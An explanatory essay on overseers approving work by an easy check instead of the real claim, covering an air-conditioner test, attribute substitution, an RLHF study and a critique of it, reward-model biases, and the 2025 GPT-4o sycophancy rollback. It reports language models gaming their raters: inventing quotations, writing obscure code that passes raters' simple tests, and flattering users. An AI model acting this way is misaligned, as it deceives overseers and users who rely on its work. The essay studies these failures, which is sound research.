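# Overseers who verify the checkable attribute instead of the consequential claim

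## What overseers check and what they need to know

People who check work can seldom directly observe what they want to know. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands fractions marks ten sums. Companies that train AI systems want correct and useful answers, and collect ratings from people who have a few minutes for each answer. An *overseer* is any person or program whose approval decides whether work is accepted, rewarded or released. The *consequential claim* is the statement whose truth decides whether approving the work was right, such as "this program is correct". A *checkable attribute* is a feature that the overseer can easily confirm and takes as a sign that the claim is true, such as "it passes these two tests". Overseers check the attribute because the claim is usually true when the attribute is present, but sometimes the claim is false and the overseer approves the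 work anyway.

### A portable air conditioner

In 2022 John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), sorted Amazon's air conditioners by customer rating. The top new portable unit, he reported in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, had 4.7 stars out of 5 and one hose running to the window. A one-hose unit takes in air from the room and cools part of it by moving heat into the rest, then blows the cool air back and pushes the hot air out through the hose. In hot weather, this draws hot outside air in through gaps around the house to replace the air pushed out. A second hose, which feeds outdoor air to the hot side of the machine, largely avoids this. Of the 104 reviews, four gave one star, and none mentioned hot air coming in.

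Professional testers had trouble with the same point. The industry's standard methods measured the flow, temperature and moisture of the air entering and leaving the machine. A test of that sort may even rank a single-hose unit above a two-hose unit with comparable parts, as the Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program for Consumer Products* (2014) explained, because the single-hose unit cools its hot side with air from the already cool room. Later federal ratings did count infiltration. But they put 80 percent of the weight on a condition in which the outdoor air is only 3°F warmer than the indoor air, as Wentworth found while preparing *Preregistration*, the April 2022 post that set out his own test in advance. With so small a difference, infiltration costs almost nothing. (The department adopted another procedure, meant to be more representative, in *Energy Conservation Program*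 (2023).)

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought Wentworth was making too much of all this. His estimate of the share of cooling lost to infiltration was

loss = (outside temperature − inside temperature) / (exhaust temperature − inside temperature).

Air leaving through the hose removes heat in proportion to the difference between the exhaust and indoor temperatures, and the air that leaks in brings heat back in proportion to the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures. With 90°F outside, 80°F inside and exhaust at 130°F, the loss is 10/50, or 20 percent. Christiano allowed for cooler exhaust and estimated 25 to 30 percent, which implies that a two-hose unit would hold a temperature difference 33 to 43 percent larger. In the comments on *Preregistration*, he estimated that the part buyers overlook is closer to 10 percent. He argued that people judge a unit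 by how cool the room gets, and much of the leaked air enters through that room's window, so they already feel most of the loss.

Wentworth then ran the test with a cardboard second hose fitted to a single-hose unit he had bought in 2019. He hung thermometers around the room and compared the indoor-outdoor temperature gap with one hose and with two. He had predicted with about 90 percent confidence that the second hose would widen the gap by at least half, and his median guess was that the gap would double. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) opens with his admission that the prediction was wrong. The gap grew by 10 percent on low fan and 19 percent on high.

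The control run explains much of the shortfall. With the machine off, the room stayed 13.1°F cooler than the outdoors, probably because the neighbouring rooms were cool and the walls slow to warm. So the machine did not cause most of the gap that Wentworth had promised to measure. When he compared room temperatures with the control run instead, he found that one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F.

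| Measure | Fan | One hose | Two hoses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor–indoor gap (preregistered) | Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| Outdoor–indoor gap (preregistered) | High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| The same gap, less the control's 13.1°F | Low | 7.5°F | 9.6°F | 28% |
| The same gap, less the control's 13.1°F | High | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | 63% |
| Cooling below the control room's temperature | High | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 96% |

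Wentworth reported the first and last of these measures, and the middle one follows from his figures by subtraction. He believed the twofold result but warned readers to be suspicious of an analysis he had chosen after seeing the data. That suspicion is fair, since the control ran in the evening, when it was cooler outside, and the size of the gain depends a lot on how one corrects for that. A second hose clearly helps, but a test of one cardboard tube in one bedroom can't establish by how much. Wentworth's preregistered metric was itself a checkable attribute, and although he had picked it carefully, it mostly failed to measure what he wanted to know.

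Another objection did not dispute the physics. A commenter who had built and shipped consumer products pointed out that the single-hose unit had cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, which is colder than many people like, so buyers had little reason to pay for more. The test supports this less well than the commenter supposed. The outdoor temperature had dropped to 82°F by the control run, so the room was near 69°F with no air conditioning, and nobody learned whether one hose can cool a room that is really too hot. Still, better measurements would not fully answer the objection. If the claim that matters is "this machine makes my bedroom comfortable", a buyer who feels comfortable has checked very nearly the right thing. Wentworth cared about a different claim, that buyers who understood infiltration would not choose to save the price of a second hose, about $20 on a machine costing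 $300 to $500. Feeling cool is poor evidence about that. The parties disagreed about which claim should be checked, and anyone who says an overseer checked the wrong thing has to specify the right one first.

### Answering an easier question

Wentworth thought the reviewers were doing what psychologists call *attribute substitution*, which is answering an easier question in place of the one asked, often without noticing. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed the idea in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), and Kahneman restated the definition in his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002). Someone sets out to assess a *target attribute* of an object, but a related *heuristic attribute* comes to mind more easily, so the person assesses that one and reports the result as a judgment of the target. People asked what share of long-distance relationships break up within a year,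 for instance, may judge by how easily they can think of examples.

The best evidence is an experiment that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973. They wrote a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who was intelligent, liked order and tidy systems, and wrote dull prose with an occasional corny pun. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The researchers had written the sketch to fit the small fields, so the rankings by resemblance and by size were negatively correlated (−0.65). They had also told the third group that the sketch was based on personality tests of doubtful validity. With evidence that weak, the third group should have ranked the fields mostly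 by size. Instead, their ranking matched the ranking by resemblance almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

These students knew what probability was. Kahneman thinks people asked a question like theirs "simply fail to notice that they are answering a different one". When they do notice, they adjust the answer or drop it. He also describes how easily an experimenter can supply the substitute question. In a survey of college students, answers to "How happy are you with your life in general?" were almost uncorrelated with the number of dates in the past month. When the researchers asked about dates first, the correlation rose to 0.66. A review form that opens with the easy items may well have a similar effect on the overall verdict at the bottom, though the survey did not test that.

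The psychological account only partly fits oversight. A heuristic attribute comes to mind automatically, but a checkable attribute is often one that somebody deliberately wrote into a procedure, knowing it was a stand-in. The confusion arises later, when a reader takes "passed the test" to mean "works". The same error can occur when the checker is a program, which has no psychology. The program confirms the feature its designers chose, and they or their customers make the larger claim.

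### Why nobody corrects the swap

The simplest cause is that checkers don't notice they have skipped a step, like buyers who feel cold air and conclude that the machine is good. People can skip even a very short check. Frederick asked students how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Half of a group at Princeton and 56 percent of a group at Michigan answered wrongly. The tempting wrong answer is 10 cents. Adding the two prices would have exposed that error, because the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

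A checker may also see the gap but lack the time, skill or equipment to close it. Wentworth chose temperature over efficiency partly because he had no easy way to measure how much power the machine drew, though he also cared more about temperature. A checker who is short of time is also less likely to notice the gap in the first place, since Kahneman cites experiments in which hurry weakened the deliberate thinking that catches a substitution.

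Or the checker notices, could do better, and gets paid, promoted or thanked for the easy check.

All three look the same from outside, as an approval without enough support, but they need different repairs. Another experiment that Kahneman describes shows how one might tell a failure to notice from a lack of skill. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and ranked eight descriptions of her present life by probability. Most ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Graduate students with statistical training made this error like everyone else. When the researchers cut the list to those two options, the error rate fell sharply among people with statistical training and stayed high among people without it. The trained participants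 already knew the rule and needed only to see that it applied. A prompt such as "what exactly are you certifying?" should help an overseer who has the skill but didn't notice that it was needed, and do little for one who lacks the skill or whose pay depends on not asking.

### What a pass is worth

An attribute is *necessary* for the consequential claim if the claim cannot be true without it. An air conditioner that blows no cool air will not cool the house, and a program that gives a wrong answer on a valid test is not correct. Failing such a check shows that the claim is false, but passing it does not show that the claim is true, because plenty of bad work may also have the attribute. An attribute is *sufficient* if having it guarantees the claim, so a pass shows that the claim is true, while a failure may leave the question open. Overseers make a common mistake when they treat a necessary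 attribute as sufficient. Many attributes that people rely on are neither. A high star rating does not guarantee that a machine is good, and some good machines lack one, so the rating can only change how likely it is that the machine is good.

How far a pass shifts them depends on the *likelihood ratio* of the check, which is how much more often good work passes than bad work does:

likelihood ratio = P(pass, if the work is good) / P(pass, if the work is bad).

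The denominator is the check's *false positive rate*, the share of bad work that gets approved. The numerator is 1 for a necessary attribute, and the denominator is 0 for a sufficient one. A pass multiplies the odds that the work is good by the ratio, so a check with a ratio of 1 provides no information.

Suppose half of all submissions are good, and that good work passes the check with probability 0.9 and bad work with probability 0.3. Good work is then 3 times as likely to pass as bad work, so a pass moves the odds that a submission is good from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, and raises the overseer's belief from 50 to 75 percent. Now suppose producers learn what the check looks for and aim for it, until bad work passes with probability 0.8. Good work is then only 1.125 times as likely to pass, and a pass raises the overseer's belief from 50 to about 53 percent.

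For example, out of 1,000 submissions, 500 are good, and 450 of those pass both at first and later. The number of bad submissions that pass rises from 150 to 400. The overall pass rate therefore climbs from 60 percent to 85 percent only because more bad submissions pass. An overseer who watched only the pass rate would think that standards had improved.

The example assumes that producers put all their new effort into passing and none into quality. This is often too pessimistic, since studying for an exam teaches people something. If the same effort also raised the share of good work from 50 to 70 percent, a pass would leave the overseer 72 percent confident that the work was good, almost the original level. But the check would contribute very little of that confidence, because the overseer would already be 70 percent confident before looking.

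Starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If only one submission in five is good and the ratio is 3, a pass raises the probability that a submission is good to 43 percent, so it is still more likely to be bad. Two checks with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 9, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to 90 percent, but only if bad work that passes one check is no more likely than other bad work to pass the second. Ten tests that all try the same easy kind of input provide little more evidence than one.

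### Training on the check

A producer can learn to pass a check without being a person or intending anything. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training language models, the systems behind chatbots. People compare or score a model's answers, and developers use those ratings to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict how well people would rate any new answer. They then adjust the language model, over many rounds, towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model scores in place of people because no one could rate so many answers by hand. Its score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people care about. The score is two steps removed from the quality of the answer, because it predicts a rating, which is itself a person's judgment of whether the answer was good. If raters approve code after running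 a couple of simple tests, the reward model learns to give high scores to code that passes simple tests.

Wentworth had this kind of training in mind when he drew his air conditioner lesson. He argued that when people label bad things as good, training selects for whatever looks good to them. In the worked example, that selection moves the 0.3 towards 0.8. He also warned that a system may behave well in training but differently elsewhere, a separate problem that better labels alone would not fix.

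How much of this to expect depends on how hard it is to recognise bad work. Wentworth and Christiano seem to disagree about that in far more cases than hoses. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guessed that Christiano thinks verifying a solution is generally easy, and that this is the root of their disagreement about AI. Researchers can investigate the question by measuring false positive rates for a given kind of work and a given kind of checker.

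## Human raters who test answers and programs under a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people approved wrong work before and after a model was trained on an imitation of their ratings. Their models, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), were small even then and are now long out of date. The study is still useful because it recorded what the raters approved, what was correct and what the training rewarded.

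In the reading task, each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and two possible answers: the right one, and the wrong one that had tempted the most people. The model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. A rater then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. The researchers hired 35 raters through the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a competition-style problem, and they could write and run tests. Each task used 250 questions. Raters saw work from the model before and after RLHF, and did not know which version had produced it.

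Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading answer and $1.50 for a wrong one, while a correct and fully confident verdict on a program earned $9. The researchers initially hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, then used a trial round to remove those who did badly, agreed with everything, cheated or were careless. Given this pay and screening, lack of time or skill is a better explanation than indifference for why the remaining raters approved wrong work.

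### Two easy tests in place of a correct program

Wen and colleagues distinguished three rewards. *True correctness* is what a developer wants. For answers to reading questions, it meant matching the choice that three to five people had settled on without a time limit. For programs, it meant passing every test supplied with the problem (34 on average), which is still a checkable attribute, though a far more demanding one than most raters use. The *human rating* was 1 if a timed rater was more than 50 percent confident that the output was correct, and 0 otherwise, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. The *training proxy* was the automatic score the model trained on.

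The researchers watched how raters worked before building a proxy for programs. Raters relied heavily on tests they wrote themselves, an average of 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. So the proxy gave a program 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 if it did not. The simplest tests were the ones that the most programs from the untrained model passed.

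This crude score had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters' verdicts on the same program. The correlation between true correctness and the verdicts was only 0.49. Passing two easy tests therefore predicted a rater's approval better than being correct did. This is fairly direct evidence that raters substituted easy tests for correctness, although it doesn't show whether they failed to notice the substitution or had no time for more tests.

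The researchers used two reward models for answers in the reading task. The task-specific model learned from earlier human judgments of answers and arguments. The general model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter prompts, compare two models' replies, and vote for the better one.

### More approval for the same quality

Raters approved more of the work after training, in all three set-ups, and they also made more mistakes.

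| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely moved. With the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, as Wen and colleagues show in their summary of that run. One can work out from this where the extra approval went. Adding the share of outputs that raters approved to the share they misjudged counts each approved wrong output twice and each correct output once. Therefore

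approved and wrong = (approved + misjudged − correct) / 2.

The share of outputs that were wrong but approved rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2, or 9.3 points, so wrong answers accounted for almost all of the 9.4-point gain in approval. If correctness stayed level on programs, wrong programs accounted for all of the gain in approval there.

Calculating the likelihood ratio of a rater's approval also requires the share of outputs that were correct. In their critique *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll put that share at about 52 percent before training and 50 percent after in the general run, and at about 35 percent for the programming model before training. With those figures, the ratio drops from roughly 1.4 to 1.05 on the reading task and from roughly 2.2 to 1.2 on programs. Before training, a rater's approval raised the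 probability that a program was correct from 35 to about 54 percent, but after training it raised the probability only to about 40 percent. These are estimates, since Wen and colleagues measured false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, and I-don't-know answers count as refusals throughout.

Raters did worse in the run with the task-specific reward model. They ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. If about half the answers were correct, as in the other reading run, raters were only about 0.7 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one.

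The raters on the reading task started with an error rate of 41 or 43 percent, only a little better than guessing between two possible answers, so training weakened a check that was already weak. The programmers' check was more informative at first, and training weakened it more.

Carelessness doesn't explain the decline. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. The error rate rose for 71 percent of raters in the task-specific reading run, 76 percent in the general one and 90 percent on programs, so a few gullible people didn't drive the averages. With only ten programmers, though, the last result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

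### What the models learned to do

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. When asked about the effects of moving money towards open-access journals, the trained version supported the wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Before training, the model often exposed its mistakes by starting to defend one answer and finishing with the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and the mistakes in its reasoning were harder to spot.

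The trained programming model produced wrong programs that passed all three to five tests a rater wrote for them. Wrong programs from the earlier version typically failed the first test. The trained model had learned to handle the kind of input that people tend to try. It can't have learned the individual tests, because the raters wrote them after training.

The trained version's code was also harder to read than the earlier version's. It used fewer helper functions and more tangled loops and conditions, and it contained fewer of the errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one pair of wrong programs, the earlier version's passed 58.1 percent of the full test set and the trained version's passed only 32.6 percent. The earlier program was laid out clearly enough for a rater to see that it had missed a condition. The rater of the trained version's program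 could not follow the code, relied on three tests instead, and approved the program when it passed all three.

As a control, the researchers trained models with true correctness as the reward and had raters judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose. Approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the proxies. Raters of programs became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. So the damage came mainly from the gap between the proxy and correctness, and training a model harder does not by itself make people worse at judging it. On the reading task, where the reward did not depend on the argument, the arguments were generally unconvincing and raters often answered that they were unsure, even though the model was right more often.

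The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input. The probe did little better than guessing, although a similar one had separated good from bad outputs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

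Three minutes is very little time for a passage that takes most people about 15 minutes to read. Wen and colleagues reply that much of the feedback companies collect comes from untrained people who spend about a minute. That makes the limit realistic, but they did not vary it, so we can't tell from the study how much an extra half hour would have lowered the false positive rate. They also used raters of only one skill level for each task.

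A different objection to the programming proxy is that some of the result was inevitable. The researchers found out how raters check programs, rewarded a model for passing that sort of check, and then found that raters approved its programs. The useful finding is that the model's programs also passed new tests from real people who were free to read the code, which was not certain for a model trained on two fixed tests per problem. The control run showed that a developer who scored programs on the full test set would have had much less of this trouble.

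The most damaging criticism came from Chandna and colleagues, who wanted to build on the work. They read the code and found that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage, so they could not check whether the argument was true. The model in training received little of the passage either, because the software cut its prompts to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged that the shortened text no longer settled the question in 86 to 88 percent of cases. A model that cannot find the right answer can earn more reward only by sounding better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

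To repair the set-up, they then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, because the original model could not take in so much text, and had the new model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose. Part of the original pattern therefore depended on the older model or its prompts.

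*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's side. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the passage on purpose to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The second point is only half convincing, because a rater with three minutes can't read the whole passage but can look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. Commenters also objected that Wen's paper had presented its set-up as standard practice and that later papers had cited it that way.

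The reading result is best taken as showing what happens when an overseer has no access to the facts that would settle the claim, and it is poor evidence of how large the effect is in well-built training. The programming result is more reliable. Software cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, and a 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense code. But the critics did not retrain the programming model, and they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

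The 2024 result has not been replicated on newer models. The one attempt found that accuracy improved instead of stagnating, but it used no human raters, so it could not measure a false positive rate. Nobody appears to have repeated the human part of the study. A stronger model can more often earn its reward by being right, so it will make fewer errors for raters to miss. But higher accuracy doesn't show whether raters catch a larger or smaller share of the errors that remain, which is the most important question raised by the results on small models.

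The closest later result comes from *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which reports that after RLHF more than 80 percent of a model's responses earned an evaluator's top rating, a 48 percent increase. On a benchmark set in a marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). Satisfaction and misleading language again rose together, but the experiment counted kinds of language and did not test whether people missed errors they were trying to detect.

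### Confident, long and tidy answers

Research before Wen's experiment had already shown that certain surface features sway raters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied the assertiveness and complexity of generated answers and asked people to mark the errors. Assertiveness distorted the marking, even though how confident an answer sounds has no bearing on how many errors it contains. People also preferred the more assertive answers overall, and their preference scores underweighted factual accuracy and consistency. The paper also found preliminary signs that RLHF made models more assertive.

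Similarly, long answers are often more thorough, so length is a reasonable clue to quality until models learn to pad their answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the ones people choose in preference data, so a reward model can learn to treat length as quality. Agreement with the user's existing beliefs is also among the features that best predict what people prefer.

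Reward models can exaggerate these tastes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to change, as nearly as possible, only one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They compared the preferences of four reward models and three general-purpose language models with the majority vote of three people, on 100 pairs per feature. The models preferred the list version 89.5 percent of the time and the longer version 60.1 percent. Across all features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of comparisons. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

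The problem seems to come from the training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers used a list, the human annotators had chosen that answer 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. A list may come with a better answer in ordinary data, but in the rewritten pairs it added no new content. Across the five features in those pairs, people's preferences had a slight negative correlation with the added feature (−0.12), while the reward models' preferences still had a positive one (+0.36).

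This study uses the human majority as its standard, which Wen's raters show can be risky. Reward models and people disagreed least about lists, in about 15 percent of cases. This is because people like lists too, so the agreement doesn't show that the list was the better answer.

### What reward models still overvalue

The RM-Bench benchmark avoids that difficulty by having reward models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer under three style conditions. In the easy condition the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the normal condition the styles match, and in the hard condition the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. A model that ignored style would score the same in all three, and guessing would score 50 percent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives results for an older and a newer family of reward models, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives results for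 an attempt to remove the bias by reweighting the training examples.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork, Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Older Skywork, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
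| *Patterning in Practice*, no correction | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| *Patterning in Practice*, corrected | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% |
| *Patterning in Practice*, corrected for length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% |

The older 27-billion-parameter model did worse than guessing when the wrong answer looked better. The best newer model got 86.5 percent of the same comparisons right. It has the same size and base model as the older Llama version, which scored 49.3 percent, so better training data probably explains most of the improvement. It still scored more than ten points lower in the hard condition than in the easy one.

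The last row shows that the benchmark itself can be misread. Someone who looked only at the hard column would choose the length-only correction (72 percent) over the fuller one (54.3 percent). But the length-only version scored below chance when the correct answer had the more elaborate style. It had largely replaced a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones, and its average on a separate general benchmark fell from 74.0 to 64.6 percent. A high score in the hard condition is also a checkable attribute, and here it did not show that style no longer influenced the reward model.

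Released models show the same overcorrection. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the Llama-based V2 model that did best in the table. For school mathematics problems, they prepared a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 and a padded correct one of about 477. An older model favoured the padded answers. The developers of several newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for longer answers, and these models penalised padding enough that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

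All five reward models still favored confident answers. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and not others. Adding the phrase to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average. When both answers were wrong, every model gave the higher score to the one without the phrase. Training a language model on such scores would encourage it to drop its hedges whether or not its answers are correct. Answers written this way misled the human annotators in 2023.

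Fein and colleagues reduced the biases towards length, confidence and answer order by finding the direction in the model's internal activity that carried each feature and removing it. Biases towards flattery and particular models' writing styles were harder to reduce this way. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that the features are hard to separate because several of them occur together in preference data and each carries some real information about quality. If developers penalise only length, training may reinforce the other features more strongly, most likely flattery and expressed confidence.

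## The GPT-4o update that passed its metrics

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version praised bad ideas, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive acts. Researchers call this habit of telling users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

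The update did well on nearly every measure OpenAI collected before the launch. The consequential claim was that the new version would be good for its users. OpenAI had written down part of that claim in its published guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, which discourage sycophancy.

### A reward for thumbs-up

OpenAI gave two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a longer post-mortem published on 2 May 2025, described the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response.

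For the April update, engineers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

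A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the data had some value. The thumbs-up is harder to interpret. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Nathan Lambert (2025) wondered who regularly clicks it, and suspected that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict the clicks and then optimised too hard against it. He also quoted the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to quit a job has a personal stake in the answer, unlike the hired raters in Wen's experiment.

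### What each test could observe

Before launching a model, OpenAI put it through four kinds of review. The last was an A/B test, in which the company gave a small number of users the new version and compared their behaviour with everyone else's.

| Stage | What OpenAI could observe | What it could not learn there |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared prompts for maths, coding, chat and personality | How sycophantic the model was, because no launch test tracked it |
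| Spot checks by experts | How the model came across to experienced designers | How often a fault occurred, or what it did to users |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Harm to ordinary users from too much agreement |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Whether the people who liked the model were better off |

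OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress, and a poor result did not directly block a launch. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes former employee Steven Adler on the main gap: OpenAI "ran no evals for sycophancy". OpenAI described the gap slightly more narrowly, saying it was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made any of that research part of the launch process.

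Another weakness of the A/B test was that one of its measures was thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A good result on that measure confirmed that the training had worked, but it was hardly independent evidence that the model was better.

### The testers' warning

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the team that ran ChatGPT had come to treat the rate at which users returned as an important measure.

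Model Behavior, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone, thought HH was off, but accounts differ on how clearly it said so. According to OpenAI, some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and that it opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But if Hill and Valentino-DeVries are right, the team had named a specific fault that somebody could have tested for.

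OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well. Lambert thinks the choice came naturally to people whose main skill is raising benchmark scores. He estimates that the company had on the order of a hundred or more signals to check. Even a hundred good results for maths and coding would provide almost no evidence about flattery, but having so many numbers makes it easy to assume that they cover everything important.

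People disagree about how far commercial pressure contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a company that needed growth and closely tracked whether users returned each day. Lambert calls the episode a training and evaluation error, and says that people who train model behaviour at several laboratories told him they were not thinking about user retention at all. Both accounts may be right, because managers who choose among candidate models partly by how often users return can select a flattering one without anyone having intended to build it.

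### The case for trusting the numbers

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts. That is easier to see afterwards. Lambert points out that models often feel odd and that it can be very hard to work out why. Testers can persuade themselves that such a model is fine or that it is faulty. Many programmers thought Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was worse than the model before it, but Lambert considered its faults minor. A company that held back every model that felt strange to somebody would release very few.

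OpenAI has not published how often its testers' warnings turn out to be right, so the strength of this argument is unknown. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one update in ten is harmful, and that testers object to 80 percent of harmful updates and 30 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 harmful ones and 27 harmless ones. An update they objected to would then have a 23 percent chance of being harmful, and a manager who launched it anyway would be right about three times in four.

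But being right most of the time is not enough. With these figures, holding back every update that testers object to is worthwhile if launching a harmful update does more than 27/8 (about 3.4) times as much damage as delaying a harmless one. It very plausibly does for a product with 500 million weekly users.

The good A/B result should not have offset the testers' concern much either. It would be reassuring only if users tended to rate harmful updates lower than harmless ones, and they probably rate flattering updates higher. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.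 Those participants still rated the sycophantic models higher in quality and trusted them more, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*. So users liking a model that experts find slightly off is roughly what one would expect if the model were sycophantic.

These experiments concerned personal disputes and did not test the April update. Lambert suggests the new version may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B averages may have been accurate without revealing serious harm in a minority of conversations. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

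Managers could also have delayed the update for a few days, rather than launching or cancelling it, while someone tested it with prompts that invite flattery. Users tried such prompts almost immediately after the release. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential.

### The rollback and the new rules

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, complaints and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

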